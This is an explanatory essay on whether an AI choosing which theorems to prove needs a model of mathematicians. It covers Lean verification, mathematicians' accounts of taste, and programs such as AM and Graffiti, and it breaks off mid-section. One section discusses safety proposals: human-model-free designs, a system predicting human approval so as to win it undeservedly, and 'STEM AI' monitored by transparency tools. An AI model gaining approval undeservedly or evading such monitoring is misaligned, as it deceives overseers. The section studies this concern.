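# Mathematical taste in AI systems: does choosing what to prove require a model of mathematicians?

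## Why a mathematics-only AI must still decide what is worth proving

Mathematical taste is judgment about which problems, definitions and results are worthwhile. Mathematicians use it to choose a question to spend years on, to settle on one definition over its rivals, and to reject a correct paper as uninteresting. Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now prove research-level theorems, and a program that is to do research on its own needs a way to choose which theorems to pursue. Taste also matters for AI safety, because some researchers hoped that a system confined to mathematics could become very capable and still learn nothing about human beings. A machine can check a proof without any information about people, but choosing what to prove is harder to reconcile with that hope because the choice seems to draw on what mathematicians value.

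### Checking a proof

A formal proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program at its core, called the kernel, accepts or rejects every step. Any single program may have bugs, so Lean's developers advise exporting a proof and checking it with several independently written programs, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*.

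The method faced a severe test in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than a year and a half to read at one line a second, eight hours a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), posted on the day of the release, gives the results of mechanical checks. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent kernels accepted the whole proof, one of them in under half an hour.

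A checker can establish that a formula follows from the axioms, but not that it expresses what number theorists mean by the Riemann hypothesis. For that, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relies on human experts. The statement was already in Mathlib, the main shared library of machine-checked mathematics for Lean, where specialists in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. So the claim that checking needs no people holds for whether the formula follows from the axioms. Explaining why anyone wanted that particular formula requires looking at 167 years of human interest in it.

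### Why a machine cannot simply prove everything

Formal mathematics is everything that follows from given axioms by given rules, whether or not anyone would care about it. Human mathematics is the very small part that people discover and value. A machine might in principle work through formal mathematics from the bottom up, without choosing what to prove, and leave people to pick out what they like.

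An AI cannot prove every provable statement, because there are far too many. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, picture formal mathematics as a network in which the nodes are provable statements and the links are single steps of deduction. They show how fast the network grows with an example they call silly. From any two proved statements A and B, logic permits the step to "A and B". Ignoring small factors, joining k proved statements in pairs gives k^2 new ones, joining those in pairs gives k^4, and after j such steps the count reaches k^(2^j). Starting from ten statements, the fifth step produces 10^32. A computer that printed a billion of them a second would need about three million billion years to print them all.

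If the ten starting statements are theorems, every item on that list is a theorem too, and a proof checker would pass them all. None of them adds anything to the original ten, because after five steps each is a string of 32 starting statements, with repeats.

Logical equivalence cannot be used to filter out theorems that repeat what is already known. Two statements are equivalent, relative to the axioms, when each implies the other, so any two theorems are equivalent because both are provable. A program that discarded equivalent statements would keep only one theorem. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a looser test, in which a theorem counts as new only if it has no easy proof from what the agent already knows. This test excludes the 10^32 conjunctions without referring to people, but it still admits many uninteresting results. For example, it can be new and very hard to prove whether any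 assignment of true and false satisfies a long, patternless formula of propositional logic, but hardly anyone would want the answer. They place such facts outside human mathematics.

A machine therefore needs an interestingness measure, a function that scores how much a statement or concept deserves attention. Faster provers make this need more pressing. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) observes that AI agents now produce conjectures and lemmas faster than anyone can read them, and that once generating them is easy, selecting among them becomes the bottleneck.

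### Conjectures, definitions and results

Selection enters mathematical research at three places, and the considerations differ from one to the next.

One decision is which conjecture to work on. A conjecture is a statement proposed without a proof, and conjectures are easy to make. A program can take any theorem of the form "if A then B" and propose "if B then A". The result is true for Pythagoras's theorem but false for the theorem that multiples of four are even, since two is even and not a multiple of four. The program can also test a property on a few hundred examples and guess that it always holds. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that such rules, though logically invalid, produce true statements far more often than random guessing does. An agent that uses them soon has more conjectures than it can try, so it must choose which to try first.

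An AI must also choose which definitions to adopt. A definition lets it treat a complicated construction as a single object. Prime numbers are the whole numbers with exactly two divisors. Numbers with exactly seven divisors are just as easy to define (they are the sixth powers of primes), but no branch of mathematics is devoted to them. The rules of logic give no reason to prefer either definition. Each new definition shortens some proofs but adds another option to try at every step of later searches, so an AI that kept every definition would have too many options to search effectively.

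Once it has a proof, the AI must also decide whether the result is worth keeping and reporting. A result that anyone could quickly re-derive from better-known ones may take more effort to remember than it saves. Barkeshli and colleagues include this kind of selection in their criteria for an autonomous discoverer, which must choose a few of its own proposals as its discoveries and explain why it chose them. They also want independent evidence that the selection was good, and they accept human evaluation as one form of it.

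Tests of AI in mathematics have mostly left people to decide what is worth proving. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems with no published solutions, all supplied by working mathematicians. Expert referees passed at least one solution on seven of them. The organisers hold that finding good conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving things, but they had no concrete proposal for measuring it, so they graded only proofs.

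### Instrumental and evaluative taste

People also use the word "taste" for instrumental taste, the ability to guess which approach will reach a goal already set. This skill is much less puzzling. Suppose a proof takes twenty steps and each step offers ten options. A blind search has 10^20 possible paths, but a prover that can reliably narrow each step to the best three options has about 3.5 billion, which a computer can handle. Training this skill doesn't require anyone's opinion of the theorem, because the prover either finds a proof or does not.

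*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) measures taste in this sense for long tasks in general. It searches records of AI agents at work for forks where an agent could have gone either of two ways. It then runs both branches to the end and compares them on an outcome measure, such as test results or a research score. A model's taste is the fraction of forks at which it picks the better branch before seeing any outcome. People may well have chosen the outcome measure, but the scoring needs no further input from them.

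Evaluative taste is mathematical taste as defined at the outset, the judgment of which goals are worth having. No event confirms this judgment the way finding a proof confirms that a proof exists, so researchers tend to score it against what other people did. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the proposals of language-model agents with the papers that a research community published after a cutoff date. This measures agreement with the community, not merit, since a proposal that nobody took up might have been good. However, experts who did not know the source judged the unmatched AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers, so a difference in preferences does not explain the whole gap. Citation counts are another such measure, but *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) objects that they track the visibility of authors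 and the prestige of journals more than the quality of research.

*What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* (2026), an essay by a working mathematician, comes close to treating evaluative taste as instrumental taste with a distant goal. It defines taste as a learned and partly unspoken model that predicts which problems, definitions and directions will prove fruitful, where "fruitful" means that they generate more mathematics, connect different areas and last. One could then measure taste by waiting to see whether its predictions come true. But "more mathematics" has to mean more mathematics worth having, since joining statements in pairs generates more theorems than any idea in history, all of them worthless. The essay's other two conditions would exclude these theorems, but, at least as usually applied, both conditions depend on mathematicians, because mathematicians draw the boundaries between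 areas and a theory lasts when they go on using it.

The essay's better argument is that part of taste does not depend on the judge. A definition that unifies three phenomena previously thought unrelated is an improvement more or less regardless of who judges it. If this objective part is large, and if someone can write it down, a machine could in principle have good taste without knowing anything about mathematicians. Writing it down has been the difficulty. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) notes that machine learning always needs an objective to optimise, and that being interesting "as judged by mathematicians" is hard to turn into one. So far, experts have mainly supplied their own intuition about a particular problem, which works for that problem but does not carry over to others.

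### The hope of keeping people out

Many plans for making AI safe have the system learn what people want from what they say, do and approve of. This gives the system a human model, which is any part of it that represents or predicts what people think, want, approve of or do. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged the field to put more effort into designs that work without one, partly because a system that can predict human approval is better placed to win it undeservedly. They gave theorem proving as an example of a task that is complex, well specified and independent of people. They did not consider their case decisive, and admitted it was unclear how a superb theorem prover would help bring about a good future.

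Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a training plan called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not thinking about anything else. Such a system could not help align other AI systems with human intentions, because that work requires thinking about humans. A mathematics-only system is the narrowest version of the plan. It is trained and used on mathematics alone, in the hope that it learns nothing about people or the wider world.

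Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged a weakness in their own proposal. They wrote that even tasks that look independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations", and that an abstract puzzle carries information about whoever designed it. A system may therefore acquire an implicit human model, which is information about people that it picks up from a task or its data although nobody asked it to model them. For example, a system trained on the problems that mathematicians have posed will meet primes constantly and numbers with exactly seven divisors almost never, so it can learn what those mathematicians care about without reading anything about people.

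How much information about people leaks into the system depends on its design. If people give the system each problem and take back each proof, it needs only instrumental taste, but people are then doing the choosing, and their problems still carry information about them. If the system chooses for itself, it needs a standard for choosing. Many current systems use a language-model judge, a large language model asked to rate how significant or interesting a result is. The judge has learned from human writing, so it brings a model of humans with it. At the other extreme is Minimo, a program described by Barkeshli and colleagues, whose language model trains only on the program's own output. So far Minimo has worked only on arithmetic and other elementary topics, and people still wrote its axioms and its rule for preferring some conjectures to others.

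Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that the human sense of what is interesting has an objective part, which a machine could compute from the structure of mathematics, and another part that comes from our experience as biological and social creatures. Nobody yet knows how large each part is, so it is unclear whether a mathematics-only system could do autonomous research, including choosing conjectures, definitions and results, without modelling people. If it does need such a model, the model might contain only a few preferences about theorems, or it might contain enough for the system to infer much more about the people who hold them.

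## How mathematicians choose problems and judge results

Mathematicians have written about their taste for more than a century. Some of their criteria describe the mathematics, some describe the abilities of the person choosing, and some describe what other people know, want or will do. A mathematics-only system could in principle apply the first kind, and it could replace criteria about a mathematician's abilities with criteria about its own. To apply criteria about other people, it would need a model of humans.

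### The criteria mathematicians state

Henri Poincaré began *Science and Method* (1908) with the problem of how to choose which facts to study. There are far more than anyone could examine, so he advised scientists to prefer those they can use many times. In mathematics, these are the facts whose resemblance to others leads to a general law. That criterion depends only on the mathematics, but his account of how mathematicians recognise such facts also depends on the mind. He believed that ideas combine unconsciously, and that an aesthetic sense admits to consciousness only the harmonious combinations, which the mind can grasp as a whole without effort. A machine with a much larger working memory could grasp more at once, so it might admit different combinations.

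In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy judged theorems by their seriousness, meaning the significance of the ideas they connect. His example of a theorem that is not serious was that only four numbers after 1 equal the sum of the cubes of their digits, one of them being 153 (1 + 125 + 27). The proof is a tedious check of cases and leads to no further results. A serious theorem has generality, meaning that its ideas appear in many other results, and it has depth. Hardy pictured ideas as lying in layers, with irrational numbers below whole numbers, and a theorem is deep if its proof has to reach a lower layer. Generality and depth are both properties of the mathematics. But Hardy called an idea significant when it connects with many others in a "natural and illuminating" way, and whether an idea is illuminating depends on who is trying to understand it.

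In "The Mathematician", a 1947 essay that Woit (2022) quotes at length in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, John von Neumann argued that mathematical ideas originate in experience of the physical world, but that almost purely aesthetic motives drive a subject once it exists. He worried that the further a subject moves from that source, the greater the danger that it splits into "a multitude of insignificant branches". He thought it could be protected by neighbouring subjects with closer links to experience and by the influence of people with exceptionally good taste. A mathematics-only system would have neither protection, except for whatever taste it picked up from its training problems.

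Even people with good taste differ over what mathematics is for. Timothy Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), distinguished mathematicians who want to understand mathematics in order to solve problems from those who solve problems in order to understand mathematics. The second group, the theory-builders, prize general theorems with many uses. In combinatorics, one of Gowers's fields, the lasting ideas are often loose principles that nobody states as theorems, so a reader looking for grand theorems can mistake the field for a collection of unrelated problems. Which culture suits a mathematician depends partly on aptitude. Gowers also thought that the theory-builders' subjects were more fashionable at the time, and fashion depends on what other mathematicians value.

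In *What is good mathematics?*, Tao (2007) gives the longest list of criteria, naming 21 qualities that can make mathematics good and adding that there are more. Some describe the mathematics itself, such as a result being exactly as strong as the known counterexamples allow. Others, such as good exposition, teaching and public relations, require an audience by definition. Some involve both, such as intuitiveness, since whether an argument is natural and easy to visualise depends on how its readers think.

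Tao found no agreement on how much each quality counts, and he gave three reasons. A field may, for example, need a unifying theory at one stage and solutions to pressing problems at another. Schools of mathematics attract people who already like the same approach. And mathematicians are good at different things. So the state of the field, other mathematicians and the chooser's own abilities all affect how much each quality counts, even among people who agree on which qualities matter.

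He also warned against pursuing one or two qualities at the expense of the rest. A field could fill up with astounding conjectures that nobody has any hope of proving, or produce ever shorter proofs of classical results and nothing new. Either field would seem active for a while and then decline. A program that maximised a single measure of interestingness would run the same risk, and it would have no rival school to object to its choices.

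### How Thurston emptied a field

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, gave a clear account of a mathematician deciding what to publish by thinking about other mathematicians. He first worked on foliations, which fill a space with thin layers, like the sheets in a ream of paper. The topic was attracting a lot of attention when he was a graduate student. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) recalls that he quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that establishes exactly which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field. They advised one another to stay out because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations.

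Thurston thought the field still had open questions, and later work supports him. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he called for further research in the introduction to the 1976 paper that had supposedly finished the subject. G. Meigniez has since returned to Thurston's ideas and shown, unexpectedly, that a well-known theorem about foliations of three-dimensional spaces has no counterpart in higher dimensions.

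Thurston blamed the exodus on two features of his papers. They were hard to learn from, because they assumed a background that few readers shared and recorded his conclusions without the thinking behind them, and they left other people little to gain. He had supposed that mathematicians wanted answers, but he came to believe that they want personal understanding more, and that they also need theorems of their own to prove because their profession gives credit for theorems.

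In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a company, describes how the same incentive affected one of his own theorems. He says he announced his best result in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk and never wrote out the proof, hoping that some young mathematician would. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's reason to write it up.

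Thurston then moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each carry one of a few standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class of spaces. This time he concentrated on explaining the concepts. He mailed course notes to about 1,200 people and was slow to state or publish proofs of theorems he already had. That left room for others to take credit, and several found their own proofs and developed useful concepts in the process. Thurston reported that the field was thriving. He also predicted that a proof of the full conjecture would not come from extending his own argument, and Grigori Perelman's proof, posted in 2002 and 2003, did use a different method.

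Thurston's account is weak evidence about why fields grow or die, because it is one man's memory of two subjects that differed in many other ways. But he is a good witness to how he made his own decisions, which is what matters for mathematical taste. He relied on beliefs about what his readers already knew, what they wanted and how they would react. Some of these beliefs could not have come from studying three-dimensional spaces. At a 1980 workshop, for example, he learned that topologists could follow parts of his proof in two minutes that would take analysts an hour, and that other parts were quick for analysts and slow for topologists.

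Thurston used his model of the audience much more to decide what to write up than to decide what to work on. His conjecture went against 30 years of trends in topology, and most topologists considered the geometry behind it an obscure side branch. They needed time just to see why it was relevant. If he had picked his problem by asking what his colleagues found interesting, he would probably have picked a different one.

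He did think that people matter to the choice of problem, because mathematicians produce human understanding and theorems are valuable as far as they help people think more clearly. On this view, a result that nobody can understand has not yet served its purpose, however deep it is. Hardy had taken nearly the opposite position and called exposition work for second-rate minds. Whether a mathematics-only system could have good taste depends partly on which of them is right, because the system would have no information about whether its results helped anyone understand anything.

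### How mathematicians agree on value

In the essay "Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research", the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh asked how automation would affect these judgments. He imagined a program that teaches itself school and college mathematics, works through every exercise in a large series of graduate textbooks, and is then distributed to mathematicians everywhere to run on their own computers, and he asked what would happen over the following decade. Part of his answer concerns how mathematicians negotiate the value of results and reach a consensus. The abstract of a Fields Institute talk on the essay, *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, adds that valuations have shifted over time and differ between groups of mathematicians, for example over whether some kinds of proof are better than others. A theorem's standing can therefore change without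 any change to its statement or proof.

A later essay, *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (Venkatesh, 2025), discusses where concepts and questions come from. It cites Edward Huntington, an American mathematician who studied axiom systems in the early twentieth century. Huntington pointed out that axioms settle the answer to a question once someone has asked it, but they never require anyone to ask it, and they don't explain why someone named one combination of symbols and not another. He attributed both the asking and the naming to human volition.

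Venkatesh uses a competition problem to illustrate how the chooser's mind affects such choices. The problem asks for all positive whole numbers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a is the same for every large n. (The only solution is a = b = 1.) Venkatesh looked at remainders on division by a prime, as number theorists do by reflex. These remainders obey most of the rules of school algebra, including division, so he could reuse what he already knew. AlphaProof, a program from Google DeepMind, worked directly with remainders on division by ab + 1, which is usually not a prime. In effect, it handled all the prime divisors of ab + 1 at once, while Venkatesh took them one at a time.

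Venkatesh concludes that arithmetic modulo a prime stands out to mathematicians because it suits human psychology, and that a machine with different limits on time and memory might have no reason to single it out. The example supports only a modest version of this claim. Both solvers used remainders, and Venkatesh says a trained number theorist can easily translate between the two arguments. The solvers differed more over which form of an idea was convenient than over which idea mattered.

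### What guides the choice of problem

Famous mathematicians use their essays to record what they want to emphasise in public. Misfeldt and Johansen (2015), in *Research mathematicians' practices in selecting mathematical problems*, interviewed 13 researchers in pure mathematics, all tenured men, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers added a question about choosing problems after they asked the first four men how they started work on a problem and all four talked instead about how they found one. One interviewee called choosing problems the hardest part of his work, and another said the great art was finding problems one can solve.

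The interviewees mentioned criteria of all three kinds. They wanted a problem that interested them, though few gave this as the only reason, and one that suited their abilities. A problem could be too easy to be worthwhile or too hard to finish. Most new problems grew out of earlier work or suited a tool the mathematician already had. One man had used the same main tool since his doctorate and let others handle the parts of a problem they were better at.

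Misfeldt and Johansen also asked about outside influences. Most of the interviewees gave little weight to funding, management, applications or colleagues' wishes, but the interests of other mathematicians came up prominently in every interview. One man named three criteria: the problem had to interest him, it had to interest other mathematicians, and he had to expect results. Another had put a line of research on hold after trouble getting a result published, although he and his collaborator found it very interesting. According to *Values of problem choice and communication* (2013), a talk abstract, mathematicians think in particular about what a few locally leading figures would make of a problem.

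Thirteen interviews are too few to show how much weight each criterion carries, and people do not always know why they chose something. The researchers could not tell whether the men wanted attention to help their careers or because they needed to belong to a group. Either way, these mathematicians use a fairly narrow model of people. It covers who the leading people in a field are and what kind of theorem they like, but leaves out much of human life.

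### Whether beauty is simplicity

Mathematicians often describe good work as beautiful. In *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty*, Blåsjö describes two schools of thought about what they mean. One starts from the mathematician's experience, and the other reduces beauty to objective notions such as symmetry or simplicity. If beauty were simplicity, a program could estimate it from something like the length of a proof, without any information about readers. The mathematician Michael Atiyah said that elegance and simplicity were more or less the same thing, and many others have agreed.

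In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) surveyed 255 mathematicians, including 146 doctoral students. Each thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated how accurately 80 adjectives described it, on a five-point scale. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together, Inglis and Aberdein concluded that proofs vary along four largely independent dimensions, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful" belonged to aesthetics, and "simple" marked the low end of intricacy.

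Inglis and Aberdein found a correlation of only 0.08 between "beautiful" and "simple", where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This was statistically indistinguishable from zero. "Difficult" was just as weakly correlated with "beautiful". "Beautiful" correlated much more strongly with "elegant" (0.75), "enlightening" (0.57) and "deep" (0.53). Contrary to Atiyah, even "elegant" and "simple" had a correlation of only 0.15. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that mathematicians link beauty with simplicity because simple proofs are easier to remember, and so come to mind when someone asks for a beautiful example.

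The result counts against the claim that simpler proofs are more beautiful. But if mathematicians dislike both convoluted proofs and trivial ones, beauty could peak in between, and a correlation of this sort would miss it. A program could still compute a middling level of difficulty. The link with "enlightening" is harder to compute, because whether a proof enlightens depends on what the reader did not understand before.

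Since each person rated a different proof, the survey could not show whether mathematicians agree. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, later gave everyone the same proof and analysed 194 responses. It proved that for any finite set of points in the plane that do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. They told half the participants that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, an anthology inspired by Paul Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of perfect proofs.

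Pure mathematicians who knew the proof's source rated its aesthetics 12.69 on average, on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with 10.55 among those who did not. Applied mathematicians and statisticians showed no such effect, probably because Erdős's joke is less familiar to them. Knowing the source did not change the ratings for precision, intricacy or usefulness, so the anthology's reputation did not raise every rating. Individual aesthetics ratings varied widely, from very low to very high.

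Mathematicians often cite their agreement about beauty as evidence that beauty is a property of the mathematics. Inglis and Aberdein instead suggest that people disagree when they judge alone and converge once they hear what others think. If they are right, a program that copied the average private judgment would differ from one that copied the profession's public judgments. But their experiment covers only one proof and found a difference of two points out of a possible sixteen, so the proof itself could still have a large influence on how people judge it.

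### The numbers mathematicians prefer

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences allows a test on a much larger scale. Neil Sloane founded it, and hundreds of mathematicians have contributed sequences. In *Sloane's Gap*, Gauvrit, Delahaye and Zenil (2011) counted how often each whole number up to 10,000 appears in it. The number 1729, the smallest that is a sum of two positive cubes in two different ways, appeared 380 times. Its neighbour 1728, which is 12 cubed, appeared 622 times, and 1730 appeared only 106 times.

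Larger numbers generally appear less often, and the count falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^1.33. Gauvrit and colleagues explain this part of the pattern without referring to mathematicians. They use algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given number. A number that a short program can output tends to have many simple properties, so it appears in many sequences. Most large numbers have no such program.

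On a graph, however, the counts form two bands separated by a nearly empty strip, which complexity does not predict. Gauvrit and colleagues drew a dividing line by eye and by percentiles, which put 18% of the numbers from 301 to 10,000 in the upper band.

| Numbers from 301 to 10,000 | Share in the upper band |
|---|---|
| Primes | 99.7% |
| Squares | 95.2% |
| Numbers with unusually many prime factors | 39% |
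| All numbers | 18% |

For comparison, they generated eight million values from random formulas, and these showed the decline but no gap. They therefore proposed that the gap has a social cause. Once mathematicians discover something about a class of numbers, they study that class more, and its members appear more often in the encyclopedia. For instance, numbers of the form 2^n + 1 are all in the upper band, although 2^n + 2 is hardly more complex.

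The comparison is weaker than it looks. The random formulas used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring, so they could not pick out primes as a class, whatever the real reason for the interest in primes. Complexity theory is also imprecise for numbers this small. It determines a number's complexity only up to an unknown constant, and every number below 10,000 takes at most 14 binary digits to write, so the constant could easily be larger than the differences in complexity between these numbers.

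Interest in primes is not obviously social either. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, so any system that studied multiplication for long would probably come across them. Primes make up about two thirds of the upper band, and Gauvrit and colleagues allow that the community's interest may have mathematical reasons as well as cultural ones. The clearest cultural cases in the upper band are numbers such as 1111 and 2222, which stand out only because people write numbers in base ten. Hardy would have put them with 153. The gap is good evidence that mathematicians' attention does not simply follow complexity, but we cannot tell from it how much of the difference comes from the mathematicians rather than the mathematics.

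### Whether social criteria are only shortcuts

Someone who hopes to build a mathematics-only system could accept all these findings and still argue that mathematicians consult one another only to save time. Nobody can explore every problem, so asking an expert is a quick way to get evidence about the mathematics. The pure mathematicians who raised their scores for a proof from *Proofs from THE BOOK* may have been doing this, since the editors of a good anthology are worth listening to. A machine that could examine the mathematics directly would not need these opinions.

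Tao's history of one theorem is good evidence for this reply. Bartel van der Waerden had proved that if someone colours the whole numbers with finitely many colours, one colour must contain evenly spaced runs of any length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. His proof gave extremely large estimates of how far one has to look to find them. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán wanted better estimates, which Tao considers an act of good taste. This led them to conjecture that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers has such runs. Endre Szemerédi proved the conjecture, and in doing so found a method for approximating enormous networks by simple ones that turned out to have many unexpected uses. Hillel Furstenberg then looked for a completely different proof and found one that connected the problem with ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems.

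Tao observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds, and he conjectures that his 21 qualities may all be aspects of a single universal notion. Peter Shor, a mathematician known for his work on quantum computing, commented on Woit's post that a theorem from one field sometimes turns out to be exactly the tool another field needs. He could think of almost no other sure sign that a line of research was worthwhile. If taste predicts connections like these, it tracks something in the mathematics itself. But Tao's example is a famous success, and a fair test would also have to include questions that once looked just as promising and led nowhere.

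Other social criteria are harder to explain as shortcuts. Thurston already had his theorems about three-dimensional spaces and knew what they were worth. He held back proofs because of how publishing them might affect other people, and no further mathematical fact would have settled whether to publish. One of Misfeldt and Johansen's interviewees had learned from his supervisor that if nobody is interested in a result, nobody will make the effort to understand it, and "you might as well not have done it". He saw other people's interest as a condition of a result's worth, not just evidence of it. Thurston also thought that mathematicians follow fads, mostly because they do not like to be lonely, and that they would probably prove more theorems if they spread out, which would make following fads a poor shortcut to proving theorems.

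But these reasons apply because the people choosing are human, or because the results are for humans. An AI has no career to protect and does not need colleagues to keep up its enthusiasm. If its task is to give mathematicians results they can use and enjoy, it needs to know what they understand and care about. If its task is to extend its own mathematical knowledge, it can ignore most of the social criteria in the interviews and in Thurston's account, losing only the evidence they provide about the mathematics.

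The machine would then have to obtain that evidence some other way. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that this is difficult because a new notion's quality depends on what people can later build on it, which nobody knows when ranking it. A program trained to rank notions therefore learns to match some existing stand-in for quality. Human experts face the same uncertainty, which is one reason they take so much notice of each other. A machine could instead have many copies of itself build on each candidate notion, but it would then have to judge the theorems they proved.

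## Programs that score their own discoveries, from AM to FERMAT

Since the 1970s, researchers have written programs that judge mathematical ideas by formula. Such a program starts with some basic mathematics, uses fixed operations to make new concepts or conjectures, and scores them to decide which to keep or build on. The formulas mostly measure features of the mathematics, such as how many examples a concept has, rather than anything about mathematicians. But people chose the starting material, the operations and the standard of success, so a program's apparent taste may belong to its designer.

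### AM and its heuristics

In his doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat treated mathematical discovery as a search in which rules of thumb, or heuristics, determine what to try next. The program, also called AM, started with 115 basic concepts, such as sets, and about 243 heuristics (published counts range from 242 to 250).

*On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, by Colton, Bundy and Walsh, describes how AM worked. AM stored each concept as a form with 25 slots for its definition, examples, conjectures about it and so on. It worked through small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or checking a conjecture against examples. As many as 4,000 tasks could be waiting at once, and AM always did the one with the highest score. Some tasks created new concepts by making a concept more general or more specific, reversing a function,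 or applying one function to the output of another. AM could also give both inputs of a function the same value, which turns multiplication into squaring.

Each heuristic that proposed a task also supplied reasons for doing it, with a number for the strength of each reason. AM combined these numbers in a formula that gave most weight to how interesting the concept involved was, which other heuristics assessed. They rated a concept as more interesting if AM had derived it in more than one way, or if all its examples shared a rare property, and as less interesting if AM had found few examples after several attempts. A combination of two functions was rated as more interesting if it had an interesting property that neither function had alone. AM could check all these conditions using only its own data.

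Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. Colton and colleagues put the number it could invent at only about 170. AM also arrived at the unique prime factorisation theorem and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It proved neither, because it could only check conjectures against examples. Most of its other concepts were either well known or useless. One tested whether two things were equal and put the answer, true or false, into a set.

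Lenat's own taste entered AM through its heuristics, many of which he found by examining how he did mathematics. Users could also influence AM while it ran by interrupting it to name a concept they liked, which raised the concept's score. Of the 43 heuristics that assessed concepts, 33 only passed on interest from elsewhere, such as from a closely related concept, so a single name could redirect much of the search. According to Colton and colleagues, naming division made AM much more likely to find the function that counts a number's divisors, and from there the primes. Lenat acknowledged that AM's best runs needed a human developer to complete them.

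Ritchie and Hanna (1984) criticized AM as an example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, where researchers built impressive programs without making their theoretical content clear. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance. This obscurity makes it hard to tell how much of AM's success came from general principles of discovery and how much from Lenat's knowledge of the results he wanted it to reach.

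Lenat later gave an explanation that relied less on the heuristics. In *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper, he pointed out that AM represented concepts as short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by altering that code. John McCarthy, who designed Lisp, had built it on ideas from the foundations of mathematics. Small changes to the code for a useful concept therefore often produced another useful concept, as when multiplication becomes squaring.

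Lenat had learned this while building his next program, Eurisko, which he wanted to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. He first applied the same kinds of change to the code for heuristics. The results were almost always useless, and often worse than useless, because Lisp is not as closely related to heuristics. He made progress only after designing a new language in which small changes to a heuristic usually made sense.

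In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown also attributed AM's success to its representation of concepts. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich contrasted this with Lenat's thesis, which had credited the heuristics. In 1987 he called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would have explained its successes and failures.

The two explanations differ in how much of AM's success they attribute to people. The heuristics partly record how one man did mathematics. Lisp is also a human design, but McCarthy's choices reflect facts about functions and computation that a machine could in principle discover, and the language contains hardly any information about what mathematicians enjoy. If AM succeeded mostly because of Lisp, its success is better evidence that a program can find good concepts without a model of mathematicians. But it is also weaker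 evidence that AM's scores captured mathematical taste, since the operations would have produced many good concepts even with mediocre scoring.

Eurisko had an explicit model of its users. It could store descriptions of individuals and groups, and use their interests to predict which topics and tasks a user would want it to work on.

### Graffiti and conjectures that add something

The mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti in the 1980s. The program mostly makes conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It starts with a collection of graphs and a list of invariants, numbers that don't depend on how a graph is drawn. One is the chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Another is the maximum degree, the largest number of lines that meet at any point.

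Graffiti conjectures that one sum of graph invariants is never larger than another. Its eighteenth published conjecture was that the chromatic number plus the radius is at most the maximum degree plus the number of points with that degree. (The radius is the number of steps from the most central point to the point farthest from it.) For a triangle, the left side is 3 + 1 and the right side is 2 + 3, so the conjecture holds. Graffiti discards any conjecture that fails for a graph in its collection.

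Far too many conjectures pass, so Graffiti also applies the Dalmatian heuristic. Suppose it has already conjectured that an invariant p is at most r1, at most r2, and so on. It keeps a new conjecture that p is at most q only if q is smaller than every earlier bound for at least one graph in its collection.

For example, suppose the only earlier upper bound on the chromatic number is the number of points. Graffiti would reject "the number of points plus the radius", which is never smaller. It would keep "the maximum degree plus one" because that is smaller for some graphs. In a chain of four points, no point joins more than two lines, so the new bound is 3 and the old one is 4.

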